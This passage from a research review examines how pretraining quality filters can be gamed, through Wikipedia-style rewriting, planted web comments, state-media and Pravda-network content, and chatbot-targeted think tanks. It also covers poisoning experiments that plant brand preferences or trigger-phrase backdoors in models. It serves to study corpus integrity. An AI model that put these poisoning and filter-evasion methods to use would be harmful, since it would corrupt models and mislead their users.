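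The gains were uneven. The score for a blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, with the haiku unchanged. A review of a cup of tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which would pass a threshold of 3 only if the developer rounded scores to whole numbers. A lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell to 4.15. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score changed least, but about 1% of the rewritten documents passed a stricter threshold of 4.

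In a repeat of the test on FineWeb-Edu, with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area. In books and literature, about three-quarters of the rewritten documents scored near or above the median of the originals.

To find the source of the problem, the researchers also had three master's students rate each of 100 documents by the rubric the language model had used. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the model's, so the small classifiers had learned from ratings that were already generous. The gap may be narrower for ordinary pages, because the researchers picked documents whose scores rose most after rewriting and included as many highly rated pages as poorly rated ones.

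### What the gain is worth

The FineWeb-Edu classifier's usual threshold of 3 keeps about 8% of tokens. If it also keeps about 8% of documents, and 6% of the rest pass after rewriting, the keep rate rises to about 13.5%. The ratio in the earlier odds formula is then 1.7. If supporters of dam removal rewrote all their pages this way and nobody else did, their share of the corpus would rise from 10% to about 16%.

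This estimate is for random web pages, most of which have little educational content. A campaign's explanatory essays probably start closer to the threshold, so more of them might cross it.

### What happened to the facts

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting inevitably introduces some errors, but they did not measure how many. Their published examples contain a few. In the tea review, the drinker guessed that chocolate chips at the bottom of the cup had made the last mouthfuls sweeter, but the rewrite states this as fact. The rewritten lesson plan ends with a new sentence recommending the activity to educators, although the instructions prohibited adding content.

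In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained small models to rewrite web pages for pretraining. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. One reward was for a better quality rating from a separate model, and three others were for keeping the original's meaning, structure and length. On 30,000 sampled pages, the rewrites kept 95% of the original key points. The trained rewriter left out up to 92% fewer key points than rewriters that worked from instructions alone, one of which wrote in Wikipedia style.

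Even a rewriter trained to be faithful can change a fact. One test page listed deaths at Gallipoli by country. The rewriter kept the numbers but called them "casualties", a word that usually includes the wounded.

Yu and Xiong also tried using the DCLM classifier's score as the quality reward. The reward quickly rose to a high level as the rewriter adopted an academic tone that raised the score. Its version of the Gallipoli page contains little that is false, but it promises "a detailed account of the casualties" and leaves out the numbers that made the page worth reading. It also uses "Additionally", one of the words that most raise a DCLM score.

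The DCLM classifier also gave much higher scores to pages from the faithful rewriter, which had never been trained on that score. The cutoff for the top tenth was 0.018 among the original pages and above 0.2 among the rewritten ones. Nearly two-thirds of the rewritten pages in the top tenth came from originals that had not been in the top tenth themselves. One was a programming question from a job interview, which rose from the 5th percentile to the 98th after the rewriter removed the sign-up prompts and set out the answer in steps.

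Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train any models on their rewritten pages, so their experiment can't show whether the extra pages would have made a model better or worse. Yu and Xiong compared models trained on different rewrites, using the top tenth of each pool by DCLM score. They scored the models on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers.

| Training text | Model with 1.4 billion parameters | Model with 2.8 billion parameters |
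|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| Half original, half Wikipedia-style rewrites | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Half original, half faithful rewrites | 0.297 | 0.367 |

The Wikipedia-style rewrites all passed the filter, but they made no real difference to the smaller model and hurt the larger one. They came from a 7-billion-parameter model, a weaker rewriter than Qwen, so better rewrites in the same style might have done less harm.

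### When an author will change a page

Researchers who study strategic classification would expect authors to adapt like this. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. It starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents would soon collect books without reading them. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, meaning methods that break no rule and involve no dishonesty but give an unintended advantage.

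They model it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant has an input x and may swap it for another input y, at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant picks the y that makes this as large as possible:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale. A Contestant therefore changes its input only if the input would be rejected and changing it to an acceptable version would cost less than 2.

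Suppose a classifier keeps pages that score at least 3, getting a page into the corpus is worth $10 to its author, and each extra point of score takes $8 worth of work. An author would then rewrite a page that scores 2, because raising it to 3 costs $8, but not one that scores 1.5, which would cost $12. The break-even score is 1.75.

Suppose that among both the 1,000 pages for dam removal and the 9,000 others, 10% already score 3 or more, another 20% score between 1.75 and 3, and the rest score lower. If only the supporters of removal adapt, 300 of their pages get in alongside 900 others, and their share rises from 10% to 25%. If everyone adapts, 300 and 2,700 pages get in and the share stays at 10%, but the corpus grows by 2,000 pages that the classifier used to reject.

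The curator could respond by raising the threshold to 4.25. Lifting a page from 3 to the threshold would then cost the full $10, so authors would only raise the scores of pages that started above 3. If every author of such a page did so, the curator would get back almost exactly the original selection. But the curator would now reject a good page that scored 3.5 if its author knew nothing about classifiers and left it unchanged. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter boundaries like this help the institution making the decision but leave other people worse off.

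Rewriting now costs very little. By Yu and Xiong's figures, their smallest rewriter processes about 100 million tokens per hour on one high-end chip, or roughly 100,000 pages of a thousand tokens each. At that cost, the model predicts that page authors would rewrite every rejected page and get it accepted. In the Wikipedia-style experiment, however, only 5 to 7% of the low-scoring documents passed after a nearly free rewrite. The main limit there was therefore the pages' content, not the cost of rewriting. A review of a cup of tea, for example, has limited educational value however it is written. The experiment may still understate what page authors could achieve, because Qwen rewrote the documents to resemble Wikipedia, not to raise their scores.

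The model also assumes that authors know the classifier perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) questions this assumption and notes that, in practice, people sometimes put effort into changing the wrong things. This objection applies most to commercial developers, whose filters are secret, while the FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC classifiers are public. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy protects a classifier for long, since outsiders can often work out how it behaves from its decisions. That is harder with secret pretraining filters, because an author usually can't find out whether a closed corpus includes a page.

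Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. The approach relies on spammers losing something when they change a message to evade the filter. For example, a message meant to spread malware is much less useful to the spammer without the link to the malware. An honest author who changes only a page's style has no such loss, so a defence that relies on it would be less effective against truthful campaigns.

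### Filtering harder on an imperfect score

A quality score can also mislead a curator when no author is trying to raise it. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, imitated the GPT-3 filter at six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each level. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Lack of text can't explain the fall, because every model was trained on the same amount.

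Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. The classifier had learned to tell ordinary web pages from pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Moderate filtering mostly removed junk, but strict filtering also removed good text of kinds that Reddit users seldom link to.

Gao trained a second classifier to recognise text that resembled books. The share of such text held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear at a lower discard rate. In both cases, the models got worse at related tests only after the matching text had become scarcer.

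Gao tested one classifier, and several tasks were too hard for the models to show any trend. The DCLM researchers found no such decline when they tightened their filter from the top 20% of pages to the top 10%, so a better reference set may allow stricter filtering before results get worse. In Mohri and colleagues' larger models, even removing only repetitive pages gave worse results than no filtering. But their filtered samples were smaller than the unfiltered one, so lost text explains part of the difference.

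### Exam questions in a haystack

Classifiers can also give high scores to pages that curators would rather leave out. In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 exam questions, with answers attached, among 99,965 documents from FineWeb. The questions came from three standard tests of language models: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and a set of hard science questions. Developers try to keep such questions out of training text because a model that has already seen them gets a misleadingly high score.

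The researchers ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5%. If a curator kept only that 5%, those questions would be about 20 times as common in the corpus as they were in the crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. The researchers' own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness, didn't raise their ranking much.

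The exam questions weren't written to score well with a classifier, but they did with DCLM's, probably because they resemble the questions and answers in its reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary web text, where the pages that common classifiers selected were closer to the standard tests than the rest of the pool was.

Godey and colleagues also searched real training data. They found the exact wording of 24% of MMLU's questions in the mixture for OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model that used DCLM text, but only 1% in the mixture for its predecessor. These estimates are rough because some questions are generic enough to match unrelated pages, and the two mixtures differ in more than their classifiers.

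The result also complicates the evidence that filters work, because a classifier that lets test questions into the training data has an unfair advantage when developers compare the resulting models' test scores. Godey and colleagues' models scored below most others of their size on tests, but a language model acting as judge tended to prefer the text written by one version of them.

A factor of 20 is much larger than the 1.7 estimated for Wikipedia-style rewriting. But this experiment compared exam questions with unrelated web pages, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from their form. A direct test would have to score the same facts written as an essay and as questions and answers.

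### When better presentation deserves a higher score

A filter ought to reward some of these gains. In one of Yu and Xiong's examples, the abstract of a philosophy paper surrounded by website buttons rose from the 36th percentile to the 96th after the rewriter removed the buttons and reworded the text. The new version is easier to read, and models trained on such rewrites did better. If the engineer turns her flow tables into clear prose, she helps her readers as well as improving her score.

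*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes improvement, which changes something that causes quality, from gaming, which changes something that merely goes along with quality. Reading more books may make a child a better student, but storing more books in the attic won't. For web pages, one can ask whether a change would still be worth making if no classifier existed. Removing stray buttons would be, but recasting a tea review as an encyclopedia entry would not, because readers learn nothing more from it.

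Wikipedia style also hides who is speaking. The engineer's original essay might say that she has worked on the river for thirty years and thinks the dam should be removed. An impersonal version could keep every fact and still read like a neutral reference work. A model trained on that version would have less evidence that one side of a dispute had selected the facts.

The defence also assumes that everyone can improve their pages equally. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied this problem in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, where some groups can adapt to a classifier more easily than others and the scores favour those groups. A ministry has staff who know how corpora are filtered, while farmers who depend on the dam's reservoir probably don't. If both sides' pages are equally accurate but only the ministry's are rewritten to suit the classifier, the ministry's share of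 the training data grows regardless of the merits of its case. Cheap language models narrow this gap, because a farmer who knows the classifier exists can ask one for help too. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulates people who ask a language model for help when a classifier is judging them.

A filter that rewards good presentation also rewards it in false text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined code from a service that deliberately feeds faulty text and programs to AI crawlers. Two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Those filters were mostly rules about form, but quality classifiers have a similar weakness. Graf and colleagues found that 47.1% of pages with planted comments passed the Dolma 3 quality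 filter. The case for rewarding better presentation applies only to text that is already true, and a quality score can't establish whether it is.

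## How much coordinated content has reached training corpora?

The quality filter that passed 47.1% of pages with planted comments is only one step between a website and a corpus. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for the whole path with a method they call HalfLife. The filters they simulated don't check facts, so most of the arithmetic also holds for accurate comments. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

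P(included) = P(the page has comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page survives curation)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced the existing comments in their copies of those pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The extraction software that the Allen Institute used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The researchers then put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's rules, language tests and quality classifier, and 5.5% passed.

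| Step | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rules about form | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language tests | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

That is about 0.13% of crawled pages. (Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction and don't explain the difference.) They point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3.

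The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because the 0.13% is a share of the pages the crawler fetched, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after curation. In Olmo 3's pipeline, 15.4% of crawled documents passed the rules and about 60% of those could pass the quality cutoff, so roughly 92,000 of a million crawled pages would remain, ignoring duplicates. If all 1,340 pages with planted comments were among them, they would make up about 1.5% of the remaining pages, over twenty times Wikipedia's share.

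But nobody could comment on every page that has a comment section. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages accepted comments without an account, which would reduce the 1.5% to about 0.33%. Counting documents also overstates how much comments contribute compared with Wikipedia, because each comment adds a few dozen words to someone else's page, whereas all the text in a Wikipedia article is Wikipedia's.

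The simulation also leaves out several obstacles. The researchers tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, at default settings that let anyone comment. Live sites have spam filters and moderators. The sample consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so the estimate assumes that the crawler visits a page after the comment goes up. Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, so another developer's filters could give a quite different figure.

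A posted comment has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of getting through. If the engineer's friends posted 1,000 comments with her flow figures under articles about rivers, and the moderators left all of them up, about 40 would survive curation. A comment's chances depend mostly on the article above it, because the filters evaluate whole pages. Pages with their original comments survived curation 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues treat as not meaningfully different from the 5.5%.

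Telling the truth might help the friends get past moderators, who are more likely to keep a relevant comment about a local dam than an advertisement. It wouldn't help much if they posted the same paragraph a thousand times, since moderators would call that spam too.

Ad text is missing from both the archived pages and the text extracted from them. The researchers found no text ads in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages, because scripts fetch the ads after a page loads and Common Crawl stores pages without running their scripts.

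### Which claims survive rewriting

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. To test how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3% of 300 pages. Text that depended on exact wording almost always disappeared. Random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and a question repeated word for word in 1.0%. When the researchers planted harmful answers with a hidden trigger phrase, the answers survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%.

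Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against hidden triggers but poorly against opinions. An honest campaign doesn't need a trigger, so it would lose only the claims that the rewriter drops, about a third of them. Its overall chance per posted comment would fall from 4% to about 2.6%.

The researchers checked whether the rewritten page still contained a claim, but not whether the claim still appeared as a reader's comment rather than as part of the article.

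### State media in Chinese web text

HalfLife estimates how much coordinated text could enter training corpora. The largest count of such text already found in a corpus comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl text.

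They compared these with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One consists of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, many of them in commercial papers. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. To compare two documents, the researchers counted every run of five words in each and computed the cosine similarity:

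similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of counts. The result is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if the counts are proportional. Waight and colleagues treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 different runs each would reach 0.2 if they shared 100, which is far more than two independent writers would produce by chance. People who read the matched pairs generally suspected that one document had copied the other or that both had copied a common source.

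About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was much higher for the subjects the state controls most closely. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword, and the rate was highest for plenums (full meetings) of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

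The researchers note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This comparison exaggerates the gap because other sites also copy Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for text matching Wikipedia articles on any site, they found that state-coordinated media was 12 times as common. The rate differs among the five older collections combined in CulturaX. It is highest in mC4, at 2.1%, according to the researchers' project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

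Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would have left 88% of the matches in the corpus. There were also about four matches for every article in the two collections, even though CulturaX had already been deduplicated. Some of these are probably copies of the same article that deduplication missed because the text had been changed or surrounded by other text. Others may share only stock political phrases.

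The count could be too low, because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state writes or shapes, but it also includes pages that quote an official text to criticise it. The corpus was built from crawls up to 2023, and the count doesn't show how a current quality classifier would treat the same pages.

#### Signs of the same text in commercial models

Developers of commercial models don't publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models themselves. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of that media, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and compared the models' endings with the real ones, allowing small differences such as punctuation. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed the state phrases at least as often as phrases typical of the rest of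 the Chinese web, even though the state phrases were harder to predict by one measure.

Messing, one of the researchers, has since rerun the test on newer models, which completed substantially more of the phrases. This could mean that the newer corpora include more state media, or only that newer models memorise more of their training data.

#### How much carries over to truthful text

Waight and colleagues didn't judge whether the matched documents were accurate. Many of the subjects with high match rates are meetings, speeches and leaders, and a report of what a plenum decided can be accurate while leaving out everything the party would rather not discuss. In this respect, the Chinese case resembles steering with truthful content more than planted falsehoods do.

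It differs in two other ways. The researchers think that the influence on models has so far been unintentional, since the state was writing for Chinese readers. They also stress that the state censors other accounts as well as publishing its own. A charity or company can publish accurate text and encourage others to republish it, but it can't remove its opponents' pages from the web.

### The Pravda network and the campaigns that failed

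The Pravda network, whose sites use AI tools to publish millions of pro-Kremlin articles, was probably aimed at language models from the beginning. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, looked for the network in Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026 as *Pravda in the pipeline*.

In November 2024, Common Crawl's archive had 37 articles from the network's main English site. A year later it had about 40,000. The site's robots.txt file and sitemap made its pages easy for the crawler to find, and DFRLab thinks the crawler probably also came to rank the domain higher. Even so, the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was collecting them.

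DFRLab concludes that this much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models, but it traced the English site's pages only as far as the crawl. In Olmo 3's pipeline, 1.2% of documents reached the final mixture. At that rate, about 500 of the site's pages would get in. Among distinct documents that passed the pipeline's rules, about a third reached the mixture, so if all the pages met both conditions, the figure would be closer to 13,000. That is unlikely because the network relies heavily on machine-made and recycled text.

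To see what had reached a model, DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model not trained to chat. It gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The model's training data end in December 2023, too early to include most of Pravda's articles, so DFRLab tried older material from RT, Doppelgänger and Glassbridge. RT is the Russian state broadcaster. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation that included a site called Reliable Russian News. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites that look independent.

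| Material | Captured by Common Crawl | Did Llama complete the text? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article with a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Only as empty pages | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge domains | With their text | Almost word for word in one case |
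| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test |

Glassbridge's articles failed to reach training corpora for the same reason as the advertisements. Its sites load articles with scripts, so Common Crawl stored the pages without the article text. An honest publisher's articles would also be missing if its site worked this way. The press releases on the same domains didn't need scripts, and Llama could complete one from Chinese state television about a documentary on the Iraq War. It could also supply the phone numbers and web addresses of companies that had paid for announcements.

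The reason Doppelgänger failed is less clear. DFRLab takes the result as a sign that pages can be in Common Crawl without reaching a model's training data, at least at Meta. That may be right, but the test could also miss pages that Meta used. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurs many times. Ten thousand different articles, each appearing once, could all be in the corpus without the model being able to recite any of them.

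The RT article and the press release may have passed the test because many other sites had carried the same text. The 17 captures of the RT article don't prove this, since deduplication would normally reduce them to one. Truthful press releases spread in the same way, and the phone numbers that Llama recalled came from ordinary company announcements.

### A closer look at the name Pravda

Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports much larger numbers than DFRLab. Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and searched for them in 29.1 billion documents from Common Crawl archives. The matches rose from 3,783 in 2013 to 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024.

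Brandizzi then searched Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's filtered corpus. The part Nvidia had labelled low quality had 2 matching documents per million, while the high-quality part had 30 per million, or 21,998 in all. Taken at face value, these figures mean the quality filter had made Russian propaganda fifteen times as common in the high-quality part.

There are good reasons to doubt that Brandizzi's counts reflect the Pravda network. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and real newspapers use the name, among them a Slovak daily and the Ukrainian news site Ukrainska Pravda. Brandizzi's search started with any web address that contained the word. About a third of the matches in the crawl were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. The counts were already high in 2020, years before the network's English site began to grow. Nearly two million matches in 2024 are hard to reconcile with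 the 37 articles that DFRLab found from that English site, though the network also runs sites in many other languages.

Brandizzi explains in a footnote that the listed domains also carry legitimate news. By comparing the matching documents with typical propaganda phrases, Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% were hardcore propaganda. At that rate, about 590 of the matching documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC would be hardcore propaganda. But the share there could be higher or lower, because Nemotron-CC is an English corpus and Brandizzi didn't analyse the English matches.

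The fifteenfold difference may simply mean that the quality classifiers score newspaper prose higher than the average web page. This would fit the earlier finding that a quality filter scored accurate and inaccurate news outlets about equally. To find out, somebody would have to check the 306 domains by hand, remove the real newspapers and count again.

### Sites written for chatbots

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that Israel was paying for a think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, whose reports were really meant for chatbots. The institute had started publishing on 6 August. In *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, an article for a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) counts 124 reports and more than 560,000 words in its first nine days. Most titles were questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as what caused the displacement of Palestinians in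 1948.

The primary source is a set of filings with the US Department of Justice under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register. Politico first reported the filings. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, whose reporter read them, the advertising firm Piro is working for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The documents include invoices for $900,000 and $100,000, both through the media company Havas, and describe the work as "factual, source-supported informational materials" meant to educate the American public.

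The funding is well documented. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Piro doesn't mention influencing chatbots in the filings, so that aim is an inference. The inference is strong, because Piro advertises a service that writes content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and the Hanover site had an llms.txt file, which makes a site easier for language models to read.

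A more explicit contract is the Israeli government's $46.5 million agreement with Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* quoted its terms, which include websites that "deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations". According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team built nine sites and a mock AI platform to test which of their pages a chatbot would use, and found that well-sourced material did best.

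#### Search and training

A chatbot can repeat a site's claims because it read the site during a web search while answering, or because the site's text was in its training corpus. A web search can lead it to repeat the claims within days of publication, and the chatbot's developer can stop this by blocking the site. If the text enters through training, it can't affect answers until the next model at the earliest, and removing it afterwards may require retraining the model.

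Most of the evidence on these two campaigns is about search. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the Hanover Institute in answers to neutral questions. The site was weeks old, so the citations almost certainly came from live search. Antipov adds that ChatGPT found several of the reports through web search but presented them with a warning about disputes over who was behind them. He also says nobody has shown that Hanover's text reached any particular model's training data.

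The evidence that Antipov describes for Parscale's sites shows that chatbots found them through search and that their pages were available for training, but not that any model was trained on them. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini have cited the sites, and Common Crawl captured their pages 912 times from January to June 2026. News reports have made bolder claims. The news outlet Drop Site concluded in July that the campaign was working, in an investigation that also appears on the Quincy Institute's site as *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, went further and reported that chatbots "had been successfully trained on" the sites.

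Those captures are about one in every 14 million pages Common Crawl collected in that time. By the same estimate as for Pravda's English site, between 11 and 300 of them would reach a corpus like Olmo 3's. Most of the sites had only a few hundred human visitors a month, so few people would have been linking to them or sharing their articles.

The people involved disagree about the results too. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but gave no data. Wolman (2026) reports in *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, that Israeli officials conceded that the state had spent millions and that the results so far were far from impressive. The officials' account is probably the better guide, because they had less reason to play down their own project than a contractor had to praise its work.

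### Accurate text with a hidden sponsor

Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, told Politico that the firm's purpose was to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". The reports cite real sources in a neutral tone, and at least one contradicts the Israeli prime minister's argument that foreign money explains antisemitism at American universities. They also rely heavily on Israeli government sources and challenge a UNICEF figure on damage in Gaza. Nobody seems to have fact-checked all 124 reports, so it is unclear how accurate Rosenberg's description is.

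Hanover disclosed its sponsor in a notice at the bottom of each page, but text extraction may discard that notice along with the rest of the footer. The model would then learn from a sourced report by an institute with an academic-sounding name, with no indication of who paid for it. Publishers who want the disclosure to survive extraction would have to name the sponsor in the body of the article.

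Genuine text can also make a doubtful source look respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that people in Russia were promoting with ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, many from real academic work. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, but carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site published these articles alongside its own "sovereignty index", which praised Russia.

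OpenAI didn't examine training data, but it found that the campaign reached few people. A quality classifier that scores one page at a time wouldn't raise the index's score because of the scholarship around it. Scoring whole sites, or a few sampled pages from each as Ostendorff proposed for the crawl, might raise it. Deduplication could also cause misattribution. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the most recently crawled of several near-copies, and if that were the Burke Institute's version, the corpus would contain a sound article under the wrong author's name.

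Only the Chinese case here has millions of documents in a corpus, unlike the Israeli sites and the Burke Institute. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of one kind of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that few people outside its country use. A few hundred English reports about Gaza, one of the most heavily covered subjects on the web, meet at most the condition of consistent wording.

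The researchers also ran a small study of public health information on 41 vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. The results suggest that health authorities influence models in a similar way to propaganda, again most clearly where a language belongs mainly to one country. National vaccine schedules are about as plain and truthful as anything an institution publishes. By the same reasoning, the engineer's essay would influence models more if she wrote it in a language with only a few pages about dams.

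## How far does a change in selection change the model?

Suppose the engineer's friends succeed, and pages favouring dam removal rise from 10% to 25% of the corpus's pages on the subject. A model that learned those proportions perfectly and sampled its answers from them would favour removal 25% of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would still favour keeping the dam, assuming all the other pages do. By the earlier formula for odds, pages favouring removal would need more than nine times the keep rate of the others before this second model favoured removal.

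Real models do neither exactly, and developers fine-tune them before people ask them about dams. So researchers have trained models with a known amount of added text favoring one side and measured how much their answers changed.

### Brand preferences in small models

After estimating what survives curation, Graf and colleagues did training runs. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, with 60 for each pair. In each run they mixed 40 from one pair into web text from Dolma 3, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They used the other 20 to test whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer with the favoured name than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the added text scored between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% that would mean no preference.

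The table gives the rise over that baseline in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs of names.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

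In the largest model, one token in 100,000 moved the preference by 11 points. Ten times as much text moved it by 19 points, and another tenfold increase added almost nothing.

These shares are small, but they involve a lot of repetition. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the lowest dose for the largest model was roughly 520,000 tokens. At around 50 tokens per text, that is about 260 copies of each of the 40 texts. Olmo 3's pipeline might have missed these copies, because it removes repeated passages only if they are at least 500 bytes long, and each text is about half that length.

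The number of favouring tokens seems to matter more than their share of the corpus. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on roughly 270,000 of them. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much other text. The match was looser at about half a million favouring tokens, where the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. A rough match makes sense if ordinary web pages seldom say outright whether Citroen or Renault is better, because then most of the other text doesn't compete with the planted claims.

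Instruction tuning, a stage of fine-tuning, removed most of the effect. Graf and colleagues used a public set of chat and safety examples that contained none of the planted text. Afterwards, at all three doses, the largest model favoured the chosen brands by only 2 to 3 points more than an untouched model did. With 20 test examples for each pair of names, a gap that small could be noise. Bigger models lost more of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%.

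The format of the text also mattered. The figures above come from texts laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried texts marked only "Q" and "A", and unlabeled plain prose, which looks most like an honest comment. Plain prose moved the largest base model (the model before fine-tuning) by 18.2 points, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.3 points below the untouched model.

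Some of that loss may come from the test format. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as its planted text, but tested the tuned models in a chat format. A preference learned from plain prose might still show when a tuned model drafts an article, for example, but the experiment didn't check this.

The set-up doesn't depend on the claims being false, so the figures should apply to true claims as well. But other pages probably support a true claim already, so a model trained without the extra text would give it a higher probability than a false one, and the extra text would change the model less.

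An earlier experiment found that planted preferences can outlast fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. Belief manipulation, the only one of their four attacks without a trigger phrase, used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, always giving the wrong answer to the factual ones. After two stages of fine-tuning, this attack still had a measurable effect, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California.

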